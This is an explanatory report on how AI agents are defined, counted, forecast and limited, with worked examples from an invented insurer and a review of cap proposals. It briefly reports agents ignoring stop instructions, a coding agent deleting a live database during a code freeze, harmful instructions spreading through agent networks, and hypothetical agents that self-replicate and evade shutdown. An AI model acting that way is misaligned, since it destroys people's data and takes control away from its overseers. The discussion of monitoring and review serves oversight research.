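# Limits on the number, speed and access of AI agents, and the problem of counting them

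## What an AI agent is and what counts as one

An AI agent is software that runs a language model in a loop. The model plans a step towards a task, acts through software tools such as a mail program or a database, observes the result, and repeats the process until it finishes. Companies use agents to write code, process documents, answer customers and move information between office systems. When something goes wrong, someone has to know which agents were running, for whom, and how to stop them. Some people also want to limit how many may run at all. Both aims require counting agents, which means deciding what counts as one. "One agent" has at least five reasonable meanings, and within one company on one day they can give totals that differ by a factor of several hundred.

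### The loop

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for the Australian government. They use the loop as the test of whether a system is an agent. The loop lets the system try something, detect that it failed, and try something else. By this test, a chatbot that answers a question and stops is not an agent, and neither is a fixed workflow in which a model fills in one step.

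The model only produces text. A second piece of software, the harness, picks out any tool requests in that text, carries them out, and feeds the results back to the model as new input. Further software, the scaffold, connects the model to particular tools and to extras such as a memory. When an agent sends an email, the model writes a request to send it and the harness carries out the request. The harness can also hold a request until a person approves it.

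### How an agent gets its access

A harness can execute a request only if the agent has permission, meaning the right to read, change or run something in a computer system. Even routine office work requires a fair amount of permission. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists managing calendars and drafting policy documents among the likely uses of agents, and notes that such agents need access to several data sources at once. To gain access, the agent presents a credential, which is a key, token or password that a system uses to identify who is acting.

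The tidiest arrangement is to give the agent its own account. In Entra, Microsoft's account-management system, such an account has a unique identifier and can have a "sponsor", the person or group accountable for the agent, whom a security team can contact after an incident. The agent can use the account to act for itself or for an employee. When it acts for an employee, the access token lists the employee as the subject and the agent as the actor, so anyone reading the records can tell the two apart.

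A developer can give an agent access to a system by pasting a key into a settings file. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes long-lived keys as often the fastest way to get a trial agent working. But any person or program that has such a key can use it, so the key doesn't identify its holder. If several agents share a key, the system they connect to can't use it to tell them apart. In a survey cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), nearly half of organisations used shared credentials for agents.

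An agent can also use an employee's account. When an employee installs an agent on a laptop, it runs under the employee's login and can open whatever the employee can open. Its actions then appear in the records as the employee's, though the employee may never have seen them. Microsoft's guidance on agent permissions describes teams that cannot say clearly whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or some mixture.

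### One task, step by step

At Tarn, an invented insurance company, an account manager asks one of the sales department's agents to send a renewal offer to every business customer whose policy expires next month. The agent shares its key with many of the department's other agents.

1. The harness gives the model the instruction and a list of tools: customer database, shared drive, mail, calendar.
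2. The model writes a request to search the database by expiry date. The harness runs the search and returns sixty names.
3. The model requests the sixty policies from the shared drive, and then the price list. There are two price lists in the folder, and it opens last year's.
4. It drafts sixty letters and requests that the mail system send them from the department's address.
5. It records each offer in the database, enters sixty follow-up calls in the calendar, and reports that it has finished.

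The job needed sixty policies, one price list and sixty outgoing messages. The key opens the whole drive and the whole database, and allows mail to any address, because it has to cover anything the department might ask for. "Broad permissions" refers to this gap between what the task needs and what the agent can reach. The combination of permissions matters more than any single one. Reading contracts is fairly harmless, and so is sending mail, but an agent that can do both can send any customer's contract to anybody, and nobody at Tarn decided to allow that. Microsoft makes the same point about an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. It also describes how the access builds up. A team starts with permission to read, then wants the agent to fix what it finds, and grants wider access than it intended.

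"Machine speed" is the other half of the problem. At ten minutes a letter, a person would need ten hours for this job, and a puzzled customer might well ring about the price after the first few. At five seconds a letter, the agent needs five minutes, and all sixty customers have the wrong offer before anyone at Tarn has opened the first letter. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can spread through a system of agents faster than a person can step in. Even a single agent may be hard to stop. The United Nations University recounts a widely circulated case in which a security researcher at Meta reported that an agent managing an email inbox began deleting messages and did not obey instructions to stop. This is only one person's account, but the agent's task was an ordinary one.

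Tarn could require the account manager to approve each letter, but she would probably read the first three and approve the rest unread. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this "consent fatigue" and describes a hypothetical user whose dozens of agents make thousands of decisions a day, too many to approve individually.

### Five units and five totals

Suppose now that the agent had split the renewal job among six copies of itself, ten customers each. Was that one agent or seven? It depends on what the person asking wants to know. Here is the whole of Tarn, with all figures invented:

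| Unit | What it is | At Tarn | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent design | The model, instructions, tools and permissions from which copies can start | 40 | Where does a shared flaw need repair? |
| Configured deployment | A design set up for one team or employee, with its own data sources | 2,000 | Who owns it? |
| Instance | One running copy, with its own task and context | 15,000 started in a day | How much is happening? |
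| Sub-agent | An instance that another agent started to do part of its task | 11,000 of those 15,000 | Whose request led to this work? |
| Credential | The key, token or password that lets agents in | 25 | What can Tarn switch off? |

An agent design has more than one deployment once a second team adopts it. Microsoft's documentation gives the example of a "Sales Assistant" that a company sets up separately for North America, South America, large customers, small and medium businesses, and startups. That is one design and five deployments, each with its own account. Ownership should be assigned to each deployment, since the person responsible for the South American agent may have nothing to do with the other four. The design still matters because every instance started from it inherits any flaw in its instructions. Reid and colleagues point out that a workforce of employees who think separately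 does not fail in quite that way.

Counting instances measures activity, but it can produce two totals. If Tarn's 15,000 instances start evenly over a ten-hour day, 25 start each minute. If each lasts six minutes on average, about 25 × 6 = 150 are running at any moment. Both "15,000 agents" and "150 agents" are true of Tarn. The choice of total matters when setting a limit. A cap of 200 running at once would hardly affect the company on an ordinary day, but a cap of 200 starts a day would prevent it from starting any more agents after eight minutes.

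Sub-agents inflate the total further. At Tarn, people and timers started only 4,000 of the day's instances, and other agents started the rest. Reid and colleagues found that commercial coding agents already hand parts of a job to worker agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that the developer of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, advertises swarms of up to 100 sub-agents. One request to such a system could add 101 to a count of instances without changing the count of deployments.

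The number of credentials is the smallest of these counts, and it matters in an emergency because revoking a credential stops every deployment that uses it. Tarn's 2,000 deployments share 25 credentials, an average of 80 deployments per credential. If Tarn revokes the sales key to stop the renewal letters, it also stops about 79 deployments that were doing nothing wrong. With an account for each agent, Tarn could stop one deployment without affecting the others. In Entra, the credentials belong to a template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint, rather than to each agent's account. An administrator can disable one account, or disable the blueprint to prevent every agent made from it from logging in. Tarn would then have 40 blueprints and 2,000 accounts. A count of these accounts could still miss some agents. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that agents made with earlier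 versions of its tools may exist only as ordinary application accounts.

Few of the usual records identify individual instances. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) observes that the tokens services issue usually identify a user or a device. A program may also put an AI system's name in its request, but that name may be false. Infrastructure engineers can tell running processes apart. Otsuka and colleagues describe short-lived certificates that can distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies of one configuration, though such a certificate authenticates the process without guaranteeing what it will do next.

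### When the copies themselves are hard to tell apart

The table assumes that at least an instance is a definite thing. Arbel and colleagues, two lawyers and a philosopher, doubt it. In their imagined case, someone lets an agent improve their slow home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with models from other companies and a cluster of small, cheap agents, and one of them uses a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI calls, the small agents no longer exist. It is unclear whether the original and its seventeen copies are one agent or eighteen.

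They answer that it depends on the law's purpose. Finding the person or company responsible requires only what they call thin identity, a link from each action to the human principal on whose behalf the agent acts. Punishing or rewarding the agents themselves would require thick identity, which groups AI systems by the goals they share. They illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. If each cares only about herself, punishing Anna for Betty's misdeeds does nothing to deter Betty. If both are content so long as either one succeeds, the law has to treat them as a single agent and punish both. But nobody can reliably identify an AI system's goals by examining the model, and its behaviour can be misleading.

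Thin identity is enough for a company such as Tarn, which wants to know whom to call and what to disable, and doesn't need to settle whether seven copies share a goal. But copying makes even thin identity hard to track. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing after a workshop on infrastructure for agents, want an identification system that can follow agents as they split, multiply and merge, and that works whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Official bodies have not settled how to identify agents. In February 2026 Booth and colleagues were still asking the public whether the data that identify an agent should be fixed or last only as long as a task.

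### Whose agents they are

So far every agent has belonged to Tarn. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs all the agents. Tarn's 2,000 deployments are an example, and Tarn could in principle list them because it has authority over every system they run on. Under federated governance, several organisations share rules. If Tarn's agents exchanged quotes with brokers' agents on a common marketplace, Tarn could see its own agents but would depend on the marketplace for information about the others. In open environments, there is no central authority. When a customer's personal agent writes to Tarn's claims desk, Tarn may not realise that it is dealing with an agent.

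Most business use is still near the first tier. Reid and colleagues report, from conversations with Australian firms and others in industry, that two patterns dominated by mid-2026: internal agents whose work staff can check, and customer-facing agents with a narrow job and strict guardrails. Organisations rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, with coding the main exception. However, consumers' agents, which don't need a compliance department's approval, had begun to use companies' services.

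### Three proposals

There are three main proposals for dealing with the number of agents. The first is to limit how many agents run and how fast they act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), for example, proposes a policy on replication and ceilings that apply to a whole collection of copies. The second, which Hadfield and colleagues recommend, is to identify every agent so that an investigator can trace its actions to a registered record and a legally responsible party. The third is to control what agents may do and let their numbers grow. The research firm Gartner (2026) gives similar advice, because it expects far more agents by 2028 and thinks that blocking them will push employees towards unsanctioned ones, although its recommended steps include an inventory of agents.

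## How many agents are forecast and how many have been observed

The three proposals all respond to an expected surge in the number of agents. That expectation rests largely on forecasts from two market-research companies, Gartner and IDC. Both expect very fast growth, but their figures for 2025 differ by a factor of thousands, and neither company defines an agent precisely enough to reconcile the figures. A few companies have also reported how many agents they already have, though their counts mix designs, deployments and running copies.

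### The forecasts

Gartner announced its forecast at a conference in London on 28 April 2026. It expects the average company in the Global Fortune 500, a list of the world's largest companies by revenue, to have more than 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. In the announcement, Gartner didn't explain how it made the forecast or what it counts as an agent.

IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025), an article that its analyst Rick Villars published in December of that year, covers the whole world. It predicts more than 1 billion "actively deployed" agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. The figure comes from a model that IDC built to track adoption by type of agent, and the article names four types:

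- agents inside an application that a company already uses
- standalone agents that a software or cloud provider runs
- agents that a company configures for itself with little or no programming
- bespoke agents, built for one company's needs

A chart in the article presents the billion as the number of agents active per day, so agents that were built and then abandoned presumably don't count. IDC expects these agents to take 217 billion actions a day. The article doesn't give the model's inputs, so readers can't check how IDC projected from 2025 to 2029.

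An older and larger forecast, 1.3 billion agents by 2028, still circulates. Microsoft (2025) cited it when announcing Agent 365, a product for listing and controlling a company's agents. According to the announcement's footnote, the number comes from an IDC "Info Snapshot" of May 2025 that Microsoft sponsored.

IDC's December forecast is hard to reconcile with its earlier one. Growth of 40 times in four years is about 2.5 times a year. At that pace the world would have roughly 400 million agents in 2028, less than a third of the 1.3 billion forecast earlier. IDC may have become more cautious in those seven months, or it may have counted something narrower. Lantern Studios' *What 1.3 billion AI Agents by 2028 Means for Business Leaders* (2025) hints at the second explanation, because it describes the 1.3 billion as including customer-facing chatbots and digital assistants. Many of those would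 fail the loop test for an agent. But Lantern is a consultancy that helps companies adopt Microsoft's products, and IDC may not share its interpretation of the number.

### Testing the forecasts against each other

Gartner and IDC describe different populations, so comparing their figures requires converting both to totals. Fifteen agents in each of 500 companies makes 7,500, and because Gartner's figure is "less than 15", the total would be lower. IDC's billion divided by 40 is 25 million. For 2028, Gartner's forecast comes to 75 million agents across the 500 companies. The table's values for the years in between are calculated on the assumption that each total grows by the same factor every year, which neither company claims.

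| Year | Agents in the 500 companies (Gartner) | Agents worldwide (IDC) | Share held by the 500 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7,500 | 25 million | 0.03% |
| 2026 | 160,000 | 63 million | 0.3% |
| 2027 | 3.5 million | 160 million | 2% |
| 2028 | 75 million | 400 million | 19% |

The bottom row is plausible, since the 500 largest companies in the world might well run a fifth of its agents. The top row is very hard to believe, because it would mean that in 2025 these companies, with all their money and software contracts, ran only one in every 3,300 agents. The two forecasts are therefore roughly consistent for the end of the period but very far apart for 2025. Gartner's forecast of 10,000-fold growth is so high mostly because its starting figure is so small.

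IDC also forecasts that agent use will increase tenfold by 2027 among the G2000, a group of 2,000 large companies that is much closer to the population Gartner considers. IDC doesn't state its starting year, but if it is 2025, growth at Gartner's rate would be about 460-fold over the same two years. This comparison is fairer than comparing 10,000 with 40, but the gap is still very large.

Different definitions could account for the whole of the 2025 gap. If the 500 companies had 5% of IDC's 25 million agents, they would have an average of 2,500 each, about 170 times Gartner's figure. At the invented insurer Tarn, counting configured deployments instead of agent designs multiplied the total by 50, and counting instances started in a day multiplied it by 375. The factor of 170 is between these two. IDC also counts agents built into purchased software, which a chief information officer could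 easily leave out when asked how many agents the company has.

Some evidence supports the idea that Gartner's 15 is a count of official projects. *Fewer Than 15 Agents. That Was the Average in 2025* (Goryachev, 2026) cites a Salesforce finding that enterprises run 12 agents on average. An average that low makes sense as a count of the agents that IT departments know by name, but not as a count of every agent that employees have set up for themselves.

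The difference in growth is harder to explain by definitions. If Gartner used one definition throughout, a narrow one would lower its figures for both 2025 and 2028, and the growth rate would stay much the same. Definitions help explain the difference only if the mix of agents changes between those years, which it may well do. A company could count 15 agents by listing its projects, then reach 150,000 once its 100,000 employees have an average of one and a half each. Gartner's announcement fits this reading, since it is about employees building agents faster than their employers can keep track. But then a good part of the 10,000-fold growth would come from counting a new kind of agent, and Gartner hasn't said whether that is what it means.

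Two companies, using different methods that remain unclear, both expect large companies to have many times more agents within two or three years. These forecasts are reason enough for a company to sort out ownership and permissions now, but they aren't a basis for choosing a ceiling on the number of agents. A government that wanted to hold that number to ten times its 2025 level would first have to decide whether large companies had started with 15 each or with thousands.

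### Seventeen tokens an action

IDC also forecasts that the billion agents will consume 3.7 trillion tokens a day, a figure that looks useful for estimating how much computing power agents will need. A token is the fragment of text, usually somewhat shorter than a word, in which a language model reads and writes. *Preparing for the Agent Economy*, a set of IDC slides (Perilli, 2026), puts this figure next to the 217 billion daily actions. Dividing the tokens by the actions gives about 17 tokens, or a dozen words, per action.

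That can't be right, because before an agent does anything, its model has to read its instructions, the list of tools and the results of earlier steps, which alone normally take up hundreds or thousands of tokens. OpenAI's *How iFood scales coding agents across 15,000 repositories* describes coding agents at the food-delivery company iFood that use tens of thousands of tokens, apparently for each run. Even if one run took a hundred actions, each would still use a few hundred tokens on average.

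The cost figures are also inconsistent. IDC puts the cost of delivering these tokens at more than $68 billion a year, or about $50 per million tokens at 3.7 trillion tokens a day. iFood's figures suggest a cost between 40 cents and $2 per million, and IDC expects the cost of an action to fall by 87%.

The problem is probably the unit. IDC's article gives the 3.7 trillion in "TeraTokens/Calls", where a call is a request from one piece of software to another. The notes on some of Perilli's slides also read "tokens/calls", but his headline slide omits "calls". If the figure mostly counts calls, each action takes about 17 of them, which is believable for a task like answering a customer's query. The $68 billion would then come to a twelfth of a cent per action, which is also believable after a steep fall in prices. The forecast of actions may therefore be sound, but the token figure is too unclear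 to use in any estimate until IDC explains it.

IDC also predicts that by 2027 the number of agents at G2000 companies will rise tenfold, while the load of tokens and calls will rise a thousandfold. Each agent would then generate, on average, a hundred times as much traffic as before, so counting only agents would miss most of the increase.

### What the forecasters sell

Gartner sells research and advice to the executives who would have to manage these agents. It announced its forecast alongside a finding that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for agents, and directed clients to two of its reports on the subject. IDC tells technology suppliers in its article that "the time to act is now" and recommends that they invest in capacity and in tools for governing agents. IDC also sells a ten-page assessment of Agent 365, a product that Microsoft launched citing IDC's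 figure.

None of this shows that the forecasts are wrong. Market researchers who were always wrong would presumably lose clients, and IDC's later forecast is lower than the one Microsoft paid for, which is not what a company trying to inflate the figure would publish. But forecasters still have an incentive to predict fast growth, because a forecast of slow growth would give a chief information officer little reason to buy advice on "agent sprawl" and would make a weak opening for a product launch. With no published method to check, readers can rely only on the forecaster's reputation, so they have reason to doubt the exact figures.

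### What companies have counted

The largest count of agents running at the same time comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. The count covers only that platform, so it is a minimum for the company as a whole. Anthropic disclosed the figure in September 2026 along with its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which is meant to let outsiders see, among other things, how well the company oversees its agents.

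It is also a count of instances running at once. If each lasted an hour, the platform would get through 720,000 a day.

Anthropic's disclosure allows a rough check on IDC's forecast. An automatic monitor examined more than 1 billion agent decisions that August, or about 1,100 a day for each of 30,000 running agents. IDC's forecast works out at about 217 actions a day for each active agent, roughly a fifth of that rate. The lower figure seems reasonable, because an ordinary office agent spends much of the day waiting for work. But the comparison is loose, because a "decision" may not be what IDC calls an action, and the monitor may also cover agents on other platforms.

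Other companies count the agents their employees have created. Madhu Narasimhan, chief information officer of the kidney-care company DaVita, told the *Wall Street Journal* that employees had created over 10,000. Landymore's *Oops* repeats this figure and also cites FICO, the credit-scoring company, as saying that 3,500 employees there create dozens of new agents every day. At three dozen each working day, FICO would add about 9,000 in a year. Neither company said how many agents are still in use a month later. An executive at Magnum Ice Cream told the same newspaper that he expected many employees to end up with the same types of agents, which the company would eventually have to consolidate.

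DaVita's 10,000 agents and Salesforce's average of 12 per company date from around the same time. DaVita may be unusual, and companies with startling numbers are more likely to get news coverage, but enthusiasm alone can't explain a gap of more than 800 times. The two figures seem to count different units, as Gartner's and IDC's forecasts do.

The newest figures, from the autumn of 2026, count runs, which can far outnumber the agent designs that produce them. Abnormal, an email-security company, reports in *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* that its agents completed an average of 77,800 investigations a day between 29 September and 28 October. A handful of agent designs could produce all of them. The total also depends on how Abnormal built its platform, which investigates an email sent to many people only once and gives every recipient the result. Over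 roughly two months, the platform turned away about 1.04 million attempts to start an investigation whose result it already had, or some 17,000 a day. Had it run those investigations, Abnormal would have reported a noticeably larger number for the same protection. iFood also counts runs, reporting more than 25,000, but doesn't say over what period.

Leave a Nest, a Japanese group, is at the other end of the range, with 44 active "dots" by 10 November. A dot is an OpenAI agent that can watch an employee's messages, calendar and files and suggest or carry out work. OpenAI's *How Leave a Nest’s CIO caught an outdated slide with his dot* is a customer story published to sell dots, but such a small number does little to promote them. It is also probably the easiest of these numbers to interpret, because a dot persists from day to day and the one in the story works for a named employee.

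Two often-repeated figures deserve less weight. In an interview with the Czech news site iDNES.cz, *AI nechodí na oběd a za hodinu pracuje*, a developer of agents said that the consulting firm McKinsey runs about 25,000 agents alongside 40,000 employees. He also cited a prediction by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that within ten years his company would have 75,000 people and 7.5 million agents. The McKinsey figure is second-hand, with no indication of what the firm counts as an agent. Huang's prediction would give Nvidia 50 times as many agents as Gartner expects the average giant company to have in 2028, and Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on.

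These counts show that some companies already have tens of thousands of agents each, so Gartner's figure of 150,000 is not absurd for a very large company. But companies choose whether to publish a count and which unit to use, and nobody has drawn a representative sample, so an average of these counts would be meaningless.

### How many of these agents are connected

A large number of agents matters more if the agents affect one another. DaVita's 10,000 agents could form about 50 million pairs. But if each agent works alone for the employee who made it, hardly any of those pairs matter, and the problems the company faces are small and separate.

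In mid-2026 the second picture was closer to the truth. Reid and colleagues found that deliberate connections between agents were rare outside coding, and they had yet to see an organisation intentionally link different agents across several business functions. Some customer-service systems have more than one agent, but usually one reads the query and passes it, with its full context, to a specialist. Often only one agent is active at a time, so they have few opportunities to misunderstand each other.

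This evidence is thin. It comes from talks with a selection of people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups, and the report's acknowledgements name only ten people consulted on industry practice. Surveys suggest somewhat more activity. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that in a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, about 15% described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, 43% were expanding their use and 42% were testing a small number. Goryachev cites Salesforce's finding that half of a company's agents cannot coordinate with the others, which suggests that the other half can.

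These may be consistent with each other, since "coordinated" in a survey may mean only that one department manages all the agents, and an agent that can exchange messages with another may never do so.

Agents can also interact without anyone connecting them. Reid and colleagues point out that assistants working for different employees may encounter each other through shared documents, calendars or code. For example, one agent might move a meeting, and another might respond by rearranging its own user's afternoon. Company records would probably miss this interaction, as would a survey question about connected agents.

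## The case for limiting how many agents run

The argument for limiting the number of agents applies even if they never interact. An agent's permissions determine how much harm each action can do, and its speed determines how many actions it takes before a person can step in. Running more agents multiplies the total harm possible, and because many agents are copies of one design, one flaw can affect many of them at once. People have to catch the errors, and a company doesn't gain more people to do this when it starts more agents. If it can't narrow the agents' permissions, slow them down or check more of their work, its only remaining option is to limit how many it runs.

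### Permissions, speed and number

A rough formula combines the first three premises:

harm before anyone steps in = agents failing × actions per minute × minutes until someone stops them × harm per action

Permissions limit the last term. Okta, which sells software for controlling logins and access, describes a case from July 2025 in which a single coding agent from the software company Replit deleted 1,206 records from a live database within seconds. Its instructions included a code freeze, an order to change nothing. But the agent had the same standing access that a person might have, and nothing checked its commands before they reached the data.

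Speed matters because people take time to notice a problem. If staff at Tarn, the invented insurer, take 15 minutes to spot the wrong price, a renewal agent with a long enough list will have sent 180 letters by then.

If 80 of Tarn's deployments have the same fault and the same workload, they send 14,400 wrong letters in that quarter of an hour. Running half as many agents would halve the total, but so would running them at half the speed or noticing the fault in half the time, so the formula gives no reason to prefer a limit on number. Supporters of such a limit also have to argue that companies are about to increase the number of agents more than any other term in the formula. Gartner expects a 10,000-fold rise in three years, and even with a 100-fold rise, a company would have to tighten its other controls a great deal to keep the total steady.

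### Copies that fail together

Running many agents is more worrying because they can all make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose each of Tarn's 2,000 deployments has a one in a thousand chance of a serious error on any given day. If the errors are independent, Tarn will have two a day on average, and more than ten on the same day about once in 330 years. Suppose instead that all 2,000 share a flaw that causes a serious error in every one of them on one day in a thousand. The average is still two a day, but the errors come 2,000 at a time, roughly every three years. A department that easily handles two errors a day may be unable to handle 2,000 in one day.

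Agents at the same company usually share flaws, because companies tend to build them all on one model to save money and simplify maintenance. One unusual input can then cause every agent to fail in the same way, a problem that *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier report from the Gradient Institute, calls "monoculture collapse". Sharing a model also weakens the common precaution of having several agents check the same answer, since they may agree only because they all made the same mistake.

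Buying from several suppliers helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement must be coincidence where a question has few possible answers. But shared errors are also to be expected because, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, few developers can afford to train the most advanced models, and those developers' training data overlap heavily.

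A cap on the total number of agents would be a blunt way to make the worst simultaneous failure smaller. At Tarn, a flaw in one design's instructions affects about 50 deployments on average, while a flaw in a model they all use affects all 2,000. Tarn could reduce the second risk without removing any agents by limiting how many deployments depend on one model. Hammond and colleagues recommend varying the models, watching for agents that behave alike, and introducing updates gradually so that a bad one doesn't reach everybody on the same day.

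Connected agents can also infect one another. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions through the ordinary exchanges of a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of infected agents doubled each round, for example, infecting a thousand agents would take ten rounds and infecting a million would take twenty. Capping the network at a thousand agents rather than a million would therefore mean a thousand times fewer agents infected, but the infection would spread just as fast, and people would have half as long to stop it before it reached every agent. This danger applies only to agents that exchange messages or read the same material, and companies had deliberately connected few of their agents by mid-2026.

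### Harm without a faulty agent

Large numbers of agents can cause trouble even when each one works as intended. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents that share a daily allowance for an outside service. Each agent uses the service whenever it helps with its own task. They exhaust the allowance long before it resets, and every task stops, even for agents that used very little. Reid and colleagues also describe simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which language models managed a shared fishery or pasture. Under neutral instructions, the models usually depleted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

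Something similar could happen to institutions outside the company. Hammond and colleagues observe that many social processes depend on limits to the number of people and what each can do. A complaints office can promise to answer every letter, for example, because most unhappy customers never write one. That changes once an agent can write the letter with no effort from the customer. Websites that treat a large number of users as a sign of popularity have the same problem. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents per person, according to Reid and colleagues.

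A more speculative argument is that many agents could together do things that none of them could do alone. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), calls this possibility "patchwork AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system able to perform any task that people routinely perform. The paper suggests that AGI might first appear in a network of specialised agents that pass work to one another, and that the network's collective ability may grow with the number of agents and how often they interact. If so, testing each agent separately would miss the most important change. But this is a hypothesis about a future network, and it gives little reason to limit agents that mostly work alone.

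### How many reviewers would it take?

Companies often respond to the risks of fast agents by having people review important actions. The time this takes each day is:

reviewer hours = agents × actions per agent × share needing review × minutes per review ÷ 60

At IDC's rate of 217 actions per agent per day, Gartner's 150,000 agents would take 32.55 million actions a day. Anthropic's automatic monitor was already examining about that many agent decisions a day in August 2026, so the volume is realistic for at least one company. Okta assumes that 5 in 10,000 operations need review because they delete something, move money, extend an agent's privileges or open sensitive data. At that rate, 16,275 actions a day would need review. If each review takes three minutes, that is about 814 hours of work a day, or 102 eight-hour shifts.

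A company with 100,000 employees could manage that by assigning about 0.1% of them to the job. The result changes completely with the share of actions that need review:

| Share reviewed | Reviews a day | Eight-hour shifts | Agents per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 326 | 2 | 74,000 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 16,275 | 102 | 1,475 |
| 1 in 100 | 325,500 | 2,030 | 74 |
| 1 in 4 | 8.1 million | 50,900 | 3 |

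Okta doesn't explain how it chose 5 in 10,000. It sells automated controls that would replace much human review, so a higher share would have helped its argument, and there is no obvious reason to suspect it of exaggerating. For ordinary office work the share may well be too low. Tarn's renewal job takes about 240 actions, because the agent has to read sixty policies, send sixty letters, and make sixty database entries and sixty calendar entries, plus a few other actions. The share is one in four if a person checks only the letters. If opening a customer's policy also counts as access to sensitive data, as it seems to on Okta's list, the share is one in two.

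If people had to check one in four of the agents' actions, a company would need about half of its 100,000 employees to do it, which would defeat the purpose of having agents. If they checked 5 in 10,000, it would need a medium-sized department. So the claim that human review can't keep up is true for companies that want people to check at least one action in a hundred, but weak for companies content with far less. A company can also lower the share people check by having them review only a sample of the letters, or by letting software approve actions that are easy to undo.

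The same formula can be used to calculate how many agents a given number of reviewers can cover. A hundred reviewers working eight hours a day can cover about 147,000 agents if 5 in 10,000 actions need review, but only about 7,400 if one in a hundred does. A company that insists on reviewing one in a hundred actions and refuses to hire more reviewers has in effect capped its agents at about 7,400. Reid and colleagues describe a control of this kind, in which an organisation sets the largest workload that a reviewer can sustain. If the queue exceeds it, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Limited review capacity is probably the best argument for a numerical cap, because a company can calculate the cap from something it can measure. But the cap would differ between companies and would change whenever the agents' work did.

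The hours in the table are also optimistic, because they assume that reviewers stay alert. Consent fatigue can reduce their attention. Reid and colleagues add that people come to trust automated results too much and, over time, may lose the skills needed to recognise an error. The records would not reveal these problems, because they show only that somebody approved the action. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Okta says that security teams already face 3,181 alerts a day and leave 40% uninvestigated. The 16,275 daily reviews would be about five times that load, though spread over a much larger department than most security teams.

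The timing of a review also matters. If the agent waits for approval, it works at the reviewer's pace and loses much of its advantage. If it carries on without waiting, a letter with the wrong price may reach the customer before the reviewer finds the mistake, and the reviewer can then only apologise.

Okta's own estimate of speed makes the number of agents look less important. Okta assumes that an agent performs 5,000 operations a minute, which would get through IDC's 217 in under three seconds. It took that rate from the limits that model suppliers place on their customers' requests, so the rate better describes what an agent could do than what a typical agent does. Still, one agent running at that rate would produce 2.5 reviews a minute, enough to keep seven or eight people busy. Fourteen such agents, running for an eight-hour day, would need about as many reviewers as 150,000 agents working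 at IDC's rate, yet they would barely count towards a cap on the number of agents.

### What the proposals would limit

Most researchers who worry about large numbers of agents ask for something other than a cap on the total. Reid and colleagues come closest to proposing one. Their controls include "population and resource caps", which are limits a platform sets on how many sub-agents run at once, how often they call other software and how much they consume. These caps have a fairly narrow purpose. When someone shuts down an agent that has started others, those others may keep running unnoticed, and a cap keeps their number small. Reid and colleagues suggest similar caps for the more extreme case of an agent that copies itself, obtains its own computing power and evades shutdown. They let each organisation decide whether to use the caps.

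Tomašev and colleagues are more concerned with speed and growth. They imagine agents trading services in a market separated from the open internet. If transactions rose suddenly, automatic circuit breakers would respond in stages, first by making transactions more expensive or restricting the fastest agents, and in the worst case by pausing all non-essential activity. An agent that created new agents too quickly would face quarantine and strict resource quotas. A tiny tax on each interaction would discourage agents from flooding one another with requests, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge its drawbacks. Under these rules, a million agents could run if their number grew slowly and their activity did not surge.

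Hammond and colleagues think restrictions on developing or deploying some multi-agent systems could be useful, but leave open what the restrictions should contain and whether they are feasible. One obstacle they mention is that agents built on openly released models are hard to restrict once people have them. Another is that the companies, users and computers involved are spread across many countries.

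*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes that regulators measure each agent's "agency level", roughly how far it can act by itself, and prohibit the development or deployment of agents above a ceiling. The paper compares this to emission standards and thresholds for nuclear material. Because a company could still run any number of agents below the ceiling, the proposal addresses the danger of a single uncontrollable agent much better than the danger of thousands of simple agents making the same mistake.

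Arbel and colleagues focus on computing power. An agent with more of it can run a larger swarm, and an agent with none can't run at all, so whoever controls the supply has leverage over what the agent does. They point out that this leverage works whether or not the agent cares about its own survival. A limit on computing power would also restrict the number of agents, although a company could use the same allowance to run a few agents that reason at length or many that reason briefly.

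Calls to slow AI development concern how capable future models become, rather than how many agents run. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* cites several such proposals, including treaties to cap the computing power used in training. Such a treaty would let companies run as many copies of existing models as they liked. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can easily duplicate a trained system and spread its training cost over millions of instances. A cap on running agents, meanwhile, wouldn't prevent a laboratory from training a more dangerous model. Someone could sensibly support either measure and oppose the other.

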